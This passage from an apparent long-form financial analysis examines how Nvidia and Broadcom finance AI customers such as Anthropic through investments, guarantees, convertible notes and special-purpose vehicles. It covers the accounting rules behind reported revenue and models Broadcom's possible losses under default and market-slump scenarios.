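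A loop like this uses up cash because the supplier has to make the chips, but a high margin means each sale uses less of it. Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 75 percent for the quarter to October 25. If it invested $1 billion in a customer that spent everything on Nvidia's chips, it would get the $1 billion back, and the chips would cost $250 million to make. It could then invest the remaining $750 million in the same way, and so on until the cash ran out. Total sales would be $1 billion ÷ (1 − 0.75), or $4 billion. Nvidia would have spent the original $1 billion making chips, and would hold shares it had bought for $4 billion, whose value depended on the customer. A guarantee could support sales without using any cash until somebody defaulted.

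That is an extreme case, and Nvidia's figures are far below it. Nvidia invested $58.1 billion in AI companies' shares in nine months. Its revenue in the last two quarters of that period was $212 billion, so even if all the investment had come back as sales in those quarters, more than 70 percent of sales would have been paid for with other money. Some buyers may have borrowed that money with a supplier's help, however. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

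Regulators also worry that they can't see who would bear the losses if AI demand fell short. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Fed counted more than $2 trillion of guarantees and long-term purchase contracts at seven large companies, including Broadcom and Nvidia, plus over $1 trillion of leases that had yet to start. Most of these commitments aren't circular, and the Fed cautions that the totals aren't comparable with debt, but their size makes the potential losses harder to trace. Foroohar (2026), in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, compares Nvidia's vendor financing to a Jenga tower.

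Defenders reply that the chips are real and that people pay to use them. In its May funding announcement, published by its investor GIC, Anthropic said its computing partnerships would help it grow "at the pace our customers need". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but its revenue did grow several times over while suppliers were financing it. Huang argued in September that Nvidia puts "a little bit of money in, and a lot of money comes back". This is a fair point about proportion, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the critics want to know where the customer got the rest of the money.

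Baker sees nothing wrong with investing in a promising customer, and Nvidia doesn't deny that it finances its customers. They disagree about whether outside revenue will grow enough to pay for the chips. Fortune treats the Ohio campus as a test of this. If revenue grows enough, suppliers will have brought forward purchases that customers could eventually afford; otherwise, they will have funded purchases that outside demand didn't justify.

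Francis cites the consultancy Bain's calculation that sustaining the construction would take an AI market of $6 trillion a year by 2031, while today's uses could reach $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion. Forecasts like this depend heavily on what people will use AI for in five years, which nobody knows.

The June vehicle's racks provide a little over 1 gigawatt and require at least $8.2 billion a year in rent. Tan said that a gigawatt could bring a lab $30 billion a year. If he is right, revenue from Claude's users could cover the rent more than three times over, leaving money for buildings, electricity and training. If a gigawatt brought in only $8 billion, the rent would use up all of it, and Anthropic would need investors or its suppliers to pay for everything else.

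## What financed sales do to reported demand

In September 2026 Broadcom forecast AI revenue of about $58 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended on November 1, $115 billion for fiscal 2027 and $230 billion for fiscal 2028. These forecasts depend partly on how much risk Broadcom is willing to take, because some buyers will pay with money that Broadcom's credit helped them raise. Yet investors treat forecasts like these as evidence of how much computing AI developers want.

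### From an order to a paying user

People use "demand" for at least five different amounts. An order is a customer's commitment to buy. Backlog is the value of orders that the supplier hasn't filled yet. The supplier records revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, and receives cash when somebody pays for them. End demand comes last, when Claude's users pay Anthropic with money that didn't come from a chip supplier.

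A fast-growing chip supplier will normally have more orders than revenue because chips take months to make, so a large gap between the two doesn't by itself mean anything is wrong. In the quarter to May 3, 2026, Broadcom's bookings exceeded $30 billion while its AI chips brought in $10.8 billion of revenue, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

Broadcom's backlog is hard to interpret because it leaves out a lot of ordinary business, including contracts of a year or less and contracts that customers can cancel freely. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the same quarter, the company put its firm commitments under multi-year contracts at $164.6 billion, including software. It expected about 30 percent of that, or $49 billion, to become revenue within twelve months. Yet its revenue for the next quarter and its forecast for the one after add up to $64 billion.

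The same racks can also appear in two companies' backlogs. Google's cloud business reported $462.3 billion of revenue under contract but not yet earned, and its finance chief told analysts that this included agreements to sell TPU hardware, as capefearadvisors notes. If Google sells Anthropic's racks and Broadcom sells Google the chips inside them, both companies' backlogs depend on the same Claude users. Adding the two backlogs would count part of that demand twice.

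A supplier can record revenue well before end demand appears. Broadcom records revenue on most of its products when title and control pass in Penang, Malaysia. The chips still have to be built into racks and installed in a data centre before anyone can use Claude on them.

Cash is usually a good check on revenue, because a supplier whose customers can't pay will report profits without collecting much money. Broadcom (2026) collected $14.2 billion of cash from its operations in the quarter to August 2. *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (Wheatley, 2026) reports a net profit of $13.1 billion for the same quarter. Broadcom was therefore collecting its profits in cash, and can't have been lending customers much of its own money.

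But this check misses guarantees, because a financing vehicle pays the seller in cash on delivery. Broadcom could guarantee every sale and still report excellent cash flow until there was a default.

Factoring, a different practice, transfers risk more cleanly. In the quarter to May 3, Broadcom sold $600 million of customers' unpaid bills to financial institutions. Broadcom keeps the cash even if a customer doesn't pay, because the institutions take the loss.

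### The inflation argument

The argument that financing inflates reported demand has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Orders that Broadcom helps to finance count in its reported figures in the same way as any others.
2. Some of those orders would not exist without Broadcom's help.
3. Broadcom's reported demand is therefore larger than what its customers would buy unaided.

How much financing raises reported demand depends on two fractions. Let *R* be reported demand, *s* the share of it that Broadcom helps to finance, and *a* the share of those financed orders that would disappear without its help. Demand without the financing is then *R* × (1 − *s* × *a*). If half of a supplier's orders were financed and a fifth of those depended on the financing, demand without it would be 10 percent below the reported figure.

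"Unaided" demand can still include purchases made with borrowed money. Few companies buy anything this large out of savings, and mortgages don't make the demand for houses fictitious. A fair comparison would let Anthropic borrow from lenders who rely only on Anthropic and the chips for repayment. Reported demand is then inflated by the orders that those lenders would have refused to fund, or that Anthropic would have dropped at the rates they charged.

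For the conclusion to apply to revenue, Broadcom must also have spare supply. Tan says the company hasn't secured enough to meet demand in fiscal 2027. If another customer would have taken the factory capacity that Anthropic's order uses, removing that order would shorten the queue without reducing Broadcom's sales. Financing would then inflate orders and backlog more than revenue, at least for a year or two.

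### Revenue from a guaranteed sale

Whether the first premise is true depends mostly on accounting rules. ASC 606, the US standard on revenue, lets a seller record a sale when the customer gains control of the goods, meaning the customer can decide how to use them and gets most of their benefit. The seller must also expect to be paid. Broadcom's stated policy is to record a sale only if it will probably collect "substantially all" of the price. An SPV that pays cash on delivery easily meets this payment requirement, even if its tenant's future is uncertain.

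Guaranteeing a product's resale value doesn't by itself prevent the seller from recording a sale. Suppose a manufacturer sells a machine for $100 and promises to make up the difference if the buyer later resells it for less than $60. The buyer can still use the machine, modify it or sell it to anyone, so the buyer controls it and the manufacturer can record a sale.

The accounting is different if the manufacturer promises to buy the machine back. Suppose the buyer can return it for $60 when used machines are likely to sell for only $30. The buyer will almost certainly return it, and so has to keep it fit to return. Under ASC 606 that is a lease, and the manufacturer has to spread its income over the lease period. This promise can cost the manufacturer the same $30 as the first one, but only the first lets it report the full sale immediately.

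US rules were stricter before ASC 606 took effect in about 2018. A manufacturer that guaranteed a buyer's resale value generally had to account for the transaction as a lease, so Broadcom might have had to report much less revenue up front from a sale like the October vehicle's.

Under ASC 460, the accounting standard on guarantees, the seller must record a liability equal to the guarantee's fair value when it makes the promise. If the guarantee comes with a sale, the seller subtracts that value from its revenue on the goods, so a $100 machine sold with a guarantee worth $3 produces $97 of revenue. The seller must also disclose the most it could have to pay, which for Broadcom was $29 billion, and record further losses if it comes to expect them.

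That $3 deduction reflects the guarantee's likely cost, which is small if default is unlikely, and doesn't correct for inflated demand. The buyer might not have gotten its loan without the guarantee. In that case, the seller reports $97 of revenue from a sale that otherwise wouldn't have happened.

The lenders described the October vehicle as buying Broadcom's chips and networking equipment, so Broadcom can probably record a sale and a guarantee in this way. The June vehicle is less clear. If Google sold it the finished racks, Broadcom would record revenue when it delivered the chips to whoever bought them, and the backstop would be a separate promise to a company that wasn't its direct customer.

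### When Broadcom leases the chips itself

The note agreement covers a different case, in which Broadcom owns the equipment and Anthropic rents it. ASC 842, the lease accounting standard, determines whether what Broadcom reports looks like a sale or like rent.

In a sales-type lease, the owner is treated as having sold the equipment. It replaces the equipment in its accounts with a claim on the future rent, and a manufacturer records revenue and profit on the first day. A lease falls into this category if it meets any one of five conditions:

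- The customer owns the equipment at the end.
- The customer has an option to buy it and is reasonably certain to do so.
- The lease covers the major part of the equipment's remaining useful life.
- The rent is worth substantially all of the equipment's value today.
- The equipment is so specialised that the owner will have no other use for it.

In an operating lease, the owner keeps the equipment in its accounts, records the rent as it earns it and writes the equipment down over time. (A third category, the direct financing lease, applies mainly when an outsider guarantees part of the value.)

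A five-year lease of TPUs could easily count as a sale. Companies usually take the "major part" of an asset's useful life to mean 75 percent, so the lease would qualify if Broadcom expected the chips to be useful for no more than six years and eight months. They usually take "substantially all" of its value to mean 90 percent. The June vehicle's rent seems to repay nearly the whole cost of its racks, so a Broadcom lease on similar terms would pass that test too. Broadcom would then report the full price as revenue before receiving any rent.

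However, the owner can record revenue at the start of a sales-type lease only if it expects to collect the rent. Otherwise, it has to treat any rent it receives as a deposit. This rule is unlikely to stop Broadcom from recording revenue at the start, given how much cash Anthropic has now.

When Anthropic pays part of its rent with a note, Broadcom gives up its claim to that rent in exchange for the note. If Broadcom has already recorded a sale, the exchange creates no new revenue. If the deal is an operating lease, Broadcom records the rent as revenue as it earns it, even though it receives a note instead of cash.

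The right to convert the notes could also affect Broadcom's profits for reasons unrelated to chips. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, Broadcom might have to carry that right at market value and report each change as a gain or loss. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's reported loss of about $80 billion to the rising value of the convertible notes it owed. A holder of notes like those would have had a gain from the same rise.

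Broadcom has disclosed little about how it accounts for the leases or the notes. The note agreement took effect during the quarter that ended on May 3, but the footnotes to Broadcom's accounts for that quarter don't mention it or explain how Broadcom would classify its leases to Anthropic. The company did warn investors that it might agree to backstops or take on more risk of customer default "to support our strategic initiatives".

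Direct leases could also make the backlog look smaller. The $164.6 billion backlog figure comes from a disclosure that ASC 606 requires for sales contracts, and rent falls under ASC 842 instead. Broadcom said the total included a long-term contract for custom AI chips signed during the quarter, but it didn't name the customer, and it signed agreements relating to both Google and Anthropic in that period. We therefore can't tell how much of Anthropic's $125.2 billion commitment, if any, is in the backlog.

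### Who must consolidate a vehicle

If Broadcom had to include a vehicle in its own accounts, it couldn't count its sale to that vehicle as revenue, because it would be selling to itself. It would instead report the vehicle's lease to Anthropic under ASC 842, along with the vehicle's debt.

Under ASC 810, as capefearadvisors explains it, a company consolidates a vehicle like this if it meets two conditions. It must direct the activities that matter most to the vehicle's results, and it must also bear the vehicle's losses or have a right to its benefits.

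Broadcom seems likely to meet the part of the test about losses, at least for the June vehicle, because it could have to pay up to $29 billion, while the equity is reportedly about $800 million. The part about control is harder to judge. As long as Anthropic pays, there is little to decide because the contracts fix the rent and repayments. The important decisions come after a default, when Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. That gives Broadcom some control, but Apollo sponsors the vehicle and owns its equity, and Anthropic uses the racks. Accountants could reasonably disagree, depending on the contracts.

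Broadcom describes Apollo as an investor partner that took on the purchase and lease agreements, which suggests it regards the vehicle as separate. Broadcom's May 3 balance sheet can't confirm this because it predates the vehicle by five weeks.

Broadcom owed $66.7 billion on May 3. Consolidating the June vehicle would increase that debt by as much as $34.5 billion, or about half, and consolidating both vehicles would more than double it. If Apollo or Anthropic consolidated the vehicles instead, Broadcom could still record its sales.

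The first premise of the inflation argument is therefore mostly true. Broadcom would record revenue from a guaranteed sale to a vehicle it doesn't consolidate, or from a sales-type lease, almost exactly as it would from a cash sale. The premise is false for an operating lease, because Broadcom would record that revenue gradually over the lease term.

### Ten billion dollars of chips, sold three ways

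Suppose Broadcom delivers chips priced at $10 billion on the first day of its fiscal year. They cost $5 billion to make, and Broadcom pays that during the year.

In the first version, a customer pays in cash. In the second, an SPV borrows the full $10 billion and pays Broadcom. Broadcom guarantees $7 billion of senior debt, about the same proportion as in the October vehicle, and the guarantee is worth $300 million. The SPV repays the senior debt in five equal yearly payments at 5.75 percent. In the third version, Broadcom leases the chips to Anthropic for $2.4 billion a year. Rent is due at the end of each year, and Anthropic pays the first year's entirely with a note. The direct lease has two columns because Broadcom might have to account for it as either a sale or a rental.

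| | Cash sale | Guaranteed SPV | Sales-type lease, paid in notes | Operating lease, paid in notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year revenue | $10.0 billion | $9.7 billion | $10.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Cash received from the buyer | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cash after production costs | +$5.0 billion | +$5.0 billion | −$5.0 billion | −$5.0 billion |
| Gross exposure at the end of the year | Nothing | $5.8 billion | $10.6 billion | $6.4 billion |

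Broadcom's position is very different in each of the first three columns, but revenue is nearly the same, so an investor couldn't tell them apart from revenue alone. An investor who also checked cash flow could identify the sales-type lease, because Broadcom would have $10 billion of sales and no cash from them. Telling the SPV from the cash customer would require the disclosure about guarantees.

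The exposure in the SPV column is the senior debt left after the first payment. For the sales-type lease, Broadcom starts with a claim worth $10 billion. The claim earns about $640 million of interest over the year, since rent of $2.4 billion a year on $10 billion of chips implies a rate of about 6.4 percent. The revenue in the table does not include this interest. At the end of the year, Broadcom holds a $2.4 billion note and a claim of about $8.2 billion on the remaining rent.

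Under the operating lease, the chips, tenant and rent are the same, but Broadcom's exposure is smaller. It consists of the $2.4 billion note and chips carried at $4 billion, assuming Broadcom depreciates their $5 billion cost evenly over five years. The $4.2 billion difference in exposure is profit that Broadcom can report in the first year under the sales-type lease but would have to write off if Anthropic paid nothing. Broadcom would lose the same amount of cash under either lease.

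If Broadcom had to consolidate the SPV, revenue in the second column would change to either $10 billion or $2.4 billion, depending on how Broadcom classified the lease. Broadcom would also start the year with $10 billion of new debt.

### How much of the forecast rests on supported financing

Broadcom does not publish what share of its AI revenue comes from sales it helps finance, but customers' plans give a rough range. Anthropic plans to deploy 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 more in 2028, which should make it Broadcom's largest XPU customer in both years, according to AlphaSense's *Broadcom Inc Earnings*.

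At Rasgon's estimate of $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic's chips would bring Broadcom $55 billion to $60 billion in 2027 and twice that in 2028, or about half of its forecast AI revenue in each year. This calculation assumes Broadcom earns the same revenue per gigawatt from every customer and ignores the two months between the end of its fiscal year and the calendar year.

The $63 billion in the October vehicle is close to what 5 gigawatts would cost at that price, so the vehicle may be paying for most of the chips Anthropic expects to deploy in 2027. However, its lenders have said only that deliveries start that year. If all the equipment arrived within fiscal 2027, it would account for up to 55 percent of the $115 billion forecast, and the part funded by Broadcom-supported debt would account for about 38 percent. If only half arrived in time, those shares would be about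 27 and 19 percent.

The June vehicle adds less to Broadcom's revenue than the total it spends. It is spending about $35 billion on a little over 1 gigawatt of capacity, roughly three times Rasgon's estimate of Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt. The difference makes sense if much of the money goes to Google and the makers of other parts. Broadcom might record only about $12 billion in revenue from those racks, spread over fiscal 2026 and 2027.

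Between a quarter and a little over half of Broadcom's fiscal 2027 AI revenue therefore probably depends on a transaction it supports. OpenAI could push the share higher, because Broadcom is arranging financing for it too. OpenAI plans 1.3 gigawatts of its own Broadcom chip in 2027, which would bring OpenAI and Anthropic together to 6.3 of the roughly 10 gigawatts that Rasgon counted.

The forecast for fiscal 2028 depends on funding that the two vehicles can't provide. If the October vehicle pays for the 2027 chips, Anthropic still needs $110 billion to $120 billion for the next 10 gigawatts. Anthropic could use its own cash. If Broadcom instead supported 69 percent of that amount, as it did in October, it would guarantee another $76 billion to $83 billion.

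The forecasts have also risen quickly. MarketBeat reports that in June Broadcom still expected $56 billion for fiscal 2026 and more than $100 billion for fiscal 2027. On May 3, Broadcom had $128 billion of binding commitments to buy goods and services, mostly inventory, nearly all of them for fiscal 2027 and 2028. These commitments are good evidence that its managers believe the orders will come, but they don't indicate whether customers would place those orders without financing.

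### What Anthropic can afford

Anthropic's revenue is the best available measure of end demand for these chips. Its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, about five times its level at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. Francis's map of AI deals lists $17.0 billion for the quarter.

Growth in that quarter was 45 percent over the previous one, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing. He blames a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's, customers' concerns about data retention, and possibly the season, and he expects growth to have picked up since. Although 45 percent in three months would be fast for almost any other company, the slowdown shows how quickly Anthropic's customers respond to a rival's better model. Anthropic's commitments depend on those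 customers continuing to buy for years.

Anthropic is also making money by some measures. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion in the third quarter, an 11 percent margin. Adjusted figures usually leave out some real costs, such as shares given to employees. Anthropic also earned that margin before it had to start paying for the 2027 chips. The Broadcom lease averages $6.3 billion a quarter, so Anthropic would need a lot of new revenue from those chips to keep its margin.

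*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at $441 billion in its headline, about half the $800 billion to $900 billion in other reports. The lower figure may leave out a category of contract, such as leases that haven't begun, but the published totals don't show whether it does. Even $441 billion is more than six times Anthropic's annualised revenue, and $900 billion is more than thirteen times.

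Anthropic has $70 billion in bills due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. To pay them, it has to increase its revenue or spend some of its savings, and it has more than enough cash to cover the difference.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, emphasises that Anthropic has to pay for its computing for years, while its customers can leave whenever they like. If demand slowed, Anthropic's revenue would fall before its computing bills did, so Broadcom's orders could stay high for some time after end demand had weakened.

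### Would Anthropic have ordered less?

The second premise of the inflation argument is about what Anthropic would have done without Broadcom's support, which probably differs between the spring and the autumn of 2026.

When Anthropic signed the expanded TPU agreement in April, the lease's average yearly cost equalled most of Anthropic's annualised revenue. The May funding round and the IPO, which make the lease look affordable now, came later. Without notes or guarantees, a careful company in that position would probably have committed to fewer chips or insisted on easier exit terms.

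By late October, Anthropic had $131 billion in cash and was about to raise much more. It could have bought everything in the October vehicle with about half of that, but it borrowed through the vehicle instead, presumably to keep cash for its hundreds of billions of dollars in other commitments. If Broadcom had refused to help, Anthropic might have ordered the same TPUs and cut something else, such as a purchase from another supplier.

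Broadcom's guarantee appears to lower Anthropic's rent only modestly. Without the interest it saved on the largest layer of the June vehicle's debt, the rent would be at most about 8 percent higher. If Anthropic cut its order by 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, an 8 percent increase would lead it to lease roughly 8 percent fewer racks.

A refusal to lend would matter more than a higher rate. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing, provided more established companies are willing to back part of the risk. It points out that lenders committed much of the money for Anthropic's build-out before its revenue jumped. Lenders were enthusiastic about debt that Broadcom mostly guaranteed, but that is little evidence of how much they would have lent without the guarantee.

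Google could also have bought the TPUs and rented them to Anthropic as a cloud service, as it already does with some of its capacity. Broadcom would then have sold the same chips to a customer with plenty of money, without having to guarantee anything. If Google would have done this, Broadcom's support changed who owned the racks and took the risk but didn't add to its sales. Google might have wanted a higher price or kept some of the chips for its own use, so its purchase wouldn't have been a perfect substitute for the financed deal.

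The table shows what different answers would imply for fiscal 2027, assuming that half of the $115 billion depends on supported financing.

| Share of supported orders that would disappear | Unaided demand | Reported demand is higher by |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $110 billion | 4% |
| 25% | $101 billion | 14% |
| 50% | $86 billion | 33% |

The 8 percent row reflects the price effect alone. I would guess the true figure was higher for the orders Anthropic placed in the spring, because some lenders would have refused to lend rather than charged more. The figure should be lower for orders Anthropic places after the IPO, as long as investors keep buying its shares. A figure as high as 50 percent is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's cash and growth, unless its revenue stalls.

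A few disclosures would narrow the range considerably. Broadcom could report how much of its AI revenue came from buyers whose debt it supports, and how much of its backlog depends on financing that nobody has committed yet. Outsiders can't work out these amounts from its customer data, because one distributor accounted for 42 percent of revenue in the quarter to May 3 and the company doesn't break down sales by end customer. Broadcom could also publish its policy on leases to Anthropic, the balance of any notes, and why it does or doesn't consolidate each vehicle.

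Those figures would show how much Broadcom finances, *s* in the formula. Estimating *a* requires information from Anthropic and its lenders. The best evidence would be the terms lenders offered without a guarantee and the number of racks Anthropic planned to order on those terms. Without those, Anthropic could report how heavily it uses the racks once they arrive. If paying customers use most of their capacity within a few months, Anthropic probably would have found a way to get most of the racks without Broadcom's help. If the racks sat idle for a year, that would suggest easy credit had led Anthropic to order too many.

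## How much Broadcom could lose

Broadcom has disclosed the most it could have to pay on the June vehicle, but its expected loss is much smaller. Gross exposure is the most Broadcom could have to pay or write off before any recoveries. Expected loss adjusts that amount for the likelihood of default and how much Broadcom would recover. If Anthropic owed Broadcom $20 billion, had a 5 percent chance of failing and would then repay 40 cents on the dollar, the expected loss would be $20 billion × 0.05 × 0.6, or $600 million. That is an average, since Broadcom would lose either nothing or $12 billion. If Anthropic failed during a slump across the AI industry, Broadcom would probably lose more than $12 billion, because Anthropic's assets would be worth less.

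### Why the ceilings do not make a forecast

Broadcom could lose at most about $114.5 billion on Anthropic: $42 billion on the notes, $29 billion on the June vehicle and about $43.5 billion on the October vehicle. It would lose that much only if Anthropic issued every note and then defaulted when both vehicles owed their maximum, and if the racks and everything else Anthropic owned were worth nothing.

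The two vehicles probably won't owe their maximum at the same time. Bank of America credit analyst Tom Curcuruto modelled the June guarantee and found it would peak at about $26 billion in September 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's *Concerns Over Debt Risk Prompt Bank of America to Downgrade Broadcom Credit* (2026). The October vehicle may still be receiving racks then. If its racks arrive evenly through 2027 and Anthropic's rent repays each batch over five years, the vehicle's senior debt would peak in December at just under $40 billion. By then the June vehicle would owe its senior lenders just under $25 billion, so Broadcom would be guaranteeing about $64 billion in all.

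The notes may add only about $8 billion to this, rather than the full $42 billion, because the vehicles may leave only that much rent for the notes to cover. The total would then be about $72 billion. Even if Anthropic could eventually use all the notes, it would take years to owe Broadcom $42 billion in rent, and the vehicles would be repaying their lenders during that time.

Broadcom could lose more than the $114.5 billion, because that figure excludes the interest that builds up on the notes, the shares Broadcom bought alongside the IPO, and any unpaid rent on racks that Broadcom leases out itself. It also excludes any future guarantees, which could be large because Anthropic still has to pay for the 10 gigawatts it plans to deploy in 2028.

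### How fast the racks lose value

What Broadcom pays after a default depends on whether the racks have lost value faster than Anthropic's rent has repaid the lenders.

Curcuruto assumed that chip prices fall 20 percent a year, and by another 25 percent if a default forces a sale. Nobody has much evidence on resale prices for these chips, because, as Bank of America notes, XPUs have no mature second-hand market.

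The cloud companies' accounts offer some indirect, mixed evidence. In early 2025 Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years. Both companies were estimating how long they would use their servers, and a server can be worth using long after its resale price has collapsed.

Broadcom's product schedule gives more reason to worry, because the company is already shipping Google a successor to Ironwood with more memory and bandwidth. Ironwood will keep working, but a tenant choosing between the two will pay less for the older chip, especially if electricity or space is limited. For now, the chip shortage supports the price of old chips, because a lab that can't get the newest TPU may gladly rent last year's.

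The table shows what Broadcom would pay for every $100 of the racks' original cost, under Curcuruto's assumption and a harsher one. Both include his 25 percent forced-sale discount. The calculation assumes that each vehicle borrowed the full cost of its racks, received them all at once and repays its senior debt in five equal yearly installments.

| Anthropic defaults after | June vehicle, prices fall 20% a year | October vehicle, prices fall 20% a year | June vehicle, prices fall 40% a year | October vehicle, prices fall 40% a year |
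|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $10 | Nothing | $25 | $10 |
| 2 years | $4 | Nothing | $25 | $14 |
| 3 years | Nothing | Nothing | $19 | $11 |
| 4 years | Nothing | Nothing | $8 | $4 |

For example, the June vehicle borrows $87 of senior debt for every $100 of racks and still owes about $70 after a year. If the racks lose 20 percent of their value a year, they are worth $80 by then but sell for only $60 in a forced sale, so Broadcom pays the remaining $10 of debt.

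On Curcuruto's assumption, the October guarantee never costs Broadcom anything, because the junior lenders absorb the whole loss. If prices fall by 40 percent a year instead, both guarantees are expensive, and Broadcom remains at risk until almost the end of the lease. Curcuruto's estimate that Broadcom could lose at most about $2.9 billion on the June vehicle therefore depends heavily on an assumption that nobody can yet check against sales of used TPUs.

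### Why the losses could come together

Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic has a lot of what lenders call wrong-way risk, the chance that a borrower defaults in the same conditions that make the collateral or guarantee worth least.

Suppose businesses decide that AI isn't worth what they pay for it and cut their spending. Anthropic's revenue falls, but its computing bills don't, and it eventually stops paying rent. Its competitors have lost customers too and have chips sitting idle, so nobody offers much for the used racks. They also cancel or postpone orders for new chips, so Broadcom loses much of the profit it would have used to pay on its guarantees. Anthropic's shares have collapsed, so converting the notes would get Broadcom almost nothing. Broadcom would want to be repaid in cash instead, but Anthropic would have none left.

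This connection makes the worst outcome much more likely. Suppose Anthropic has a 5 percent chance of defaulting and chip prices have a 10 percent chance of collapsing. If the two events were unrelated, the chance of both would be 0.5 percent. If chip prices collapse in 60 percent of the cases where Anthropic defaults, the chance of both is 3 percent, six times as high.

Semafor compares big technology companies' support for AI borrowers to Fannie Mae's guarantees of American mortgages. The comparison also applies to wrong-way risk. Fannie Mae could easily afford defaults in one city, but it needed a government rescue when house prices fell across the country in 2008. Broadcom is better diversified, since software provided 30 percent of its revenue in the August quarter, but its guarantees for Anthropic all depend on the price of AI chips.

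Broadcom's right to take over a lease helps most if only Anthropic is in trouble, because Google or another lab might then rent the racks at a good price. In a general slump, Google would probably have spare TPUs of its own, and Broadcom might have to pay rent on racks it can't rent out.

### Three scenarios for the end of 2028

Anthropic has enough cash to make a default in 2027 unlikely, so these scenarios are set at the end of 2028. On the repayment schedules used above, the June vehicle would still owe its senior lenders about $19 billion and the October vehicle about $31 billion. If Anthropic has also issued $20 billion of notes, Broadcom's gross exposure would be about $70 billion, before interest and any later deals.

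| | Anthropic pays | Anthropic fails alone | The whole market slumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of used racks | No sale | Down 20% a year | 20% of original cost |
| Recovered on the notes | In full | 40% | 10% |
| Loss on the June guarantee | Nothing | Nothing | $12 billion |
| Loss on the October guarantee | Nothing | Nothing | $18 billion |
| Loss on the notes | Nothing | $12 billion | $18 billion |
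| Total loss | Nothing | $12 billion | $48 billion |

If Anthropic pays, the guarantees expire without costing Broadcom anything, and $20 billion of notes earn $1.8 billion in the first year at 9 percent. Broadcom could also gain if the notes convert into shares. If the conversion price were fixed at $83 and the shares reached $166, the original $20 billion would convert into shares worth $40 billion. The $20 billion profit would more than cover the $12 billion Broadcom loses in the second scenario, but the conversion price is blacked out, so the actual gain could be much smaller.

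In the second scenario, Anthropic loses its customers to a rival with a better model, but AI use keeps growing and chips remain scarce. The racks lose 20 percent of their value each year but sell without a forced-sale discount because buyers are waiting. The June racks sell for about $23 billion and the October racks for about $45 billion, which is enough to repay the senior lenders in full. Anthropic's other suppliers can find new tenants for the capacity they had reserved for it, so they claim less from its remaining assets and Broadcom recovers 40 percent on its notes. Broadcom loses its largest XPU customer but could redirect some of its supply to others.

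In the slump, the suppliers can't find new tenants, and all of them claim unpaid rent from Anthropic at once. Broadcom recovers 10 percent on the notes. The June racks sell for about $7 billion and the October racks for about $13 billion, and Broadcom has to pay the senior lenders whatever they are still owed after the sales.

For illustration, suppose the chances of the three scenarios are 90, 7 and 3 percent. Broadcom's expected loss is then about $2.3 billion. The slump accounts for about $1.4 billion of it, even though it is less than half as likely as Anthropic failing alone. A year or two of interest on the notes would cover the expected loss, so the financing could be a sensible bet on average and still expose Broadcom to a very large loss.

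Broadcom's profit on the chips would offset at least part of any guarantee payment. If it received the full $63 billion from the October vehicle for chips that cost half that to make, it would be about $13 billion ahead after paying $18 billion on the guarantee. The June vehicle is riskier because Broadcom may have received only about $12 billion of the money that vehicle spent. If Broadcom's chips cost $6 billion to make, a $12 billion guarantee payment would leave it $6 billion worse off than if it had never made the sale.

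### What Broadcom could absorb

Broadcom had $24.0 billion of cash and $59.4 billion of debt on August 2 (Broadcom, 2026). Its free cash flow in the quarter ending that day was a record $13.7 billion, and at that pace a $48 billion loss would use up about three and a half quarters of free cash flow. If Broadcom borrowed the whole amount, its debt would rise to about $107 billion.

By 2028 Broadcom should be able to afford much more. Bank of America forecasts free cash flow of $97.9 billion in fiscal 2027, up from $26.9 billion in fiscal 2025. But most of the increase depends on AI chips, so it would shrink or disappear in the slump that would cause the $48 billion loss. Broadcom's ability to pay is therefore also subject to some wrong-way risk.

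The software business is a better guide to what would remain. At the August quarter's pace, it earns an adjusted operating profit of about $29 billion a year. After about $3 billion in interest and perhaps $4 billion in tax, about $22 billion is left, or $10 billion after the current dividend. Broadcom would need almost five years of software profit to cover a $48 billion loss while paying the dividend, or a little over two years without it. This estimate is somewhat cautious because Broadcom also earns something from its other chips.

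Broadcom might lose even more on its own purchases than on the two guarantees. Broadcom says its binding commitments to suppliers as of May 2026 included $72.9 billion for fiscal 2028, mostly for inventory. If it had that much on order when a slump began and could use only half, it would lose about $36 billion, compared with $30 billion on the guarantees. It could probably persuade some suppliers to accept delays. A chipmaker that sold only for cash would face much of the same risk, though it might have ordered less if its customers couldn't get supplier-backed financing.

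Bank of America tested how such losses would affect Broadcom's leverage, meaning its debt divided by its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. In normal conditions, the bank expects the ratio to fall from 0.8 in 2026 to 0.4 in 2028. With widespread defaults and no earnings from AI, it would rise to about 2.2. If Broadcom also found no buyers for the chips and had to take all the financing platform's debt onto its own balance sheet, its net leverage, which subtracts cash from debt, would reach about 3 by the end of 2028.

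The bank thinks that even with that result, Broadcom could have an investment-grade rating, which lenders regard as relatively safe. This is probably the best reply to fears that the guarantees could ruin Broadcom, because the test removes the AI profits as well as adding the losses. Shareholders could still suffer, since the test assumes Broadcom buys back no shares.

### OpenAI and the $370 billion estimate

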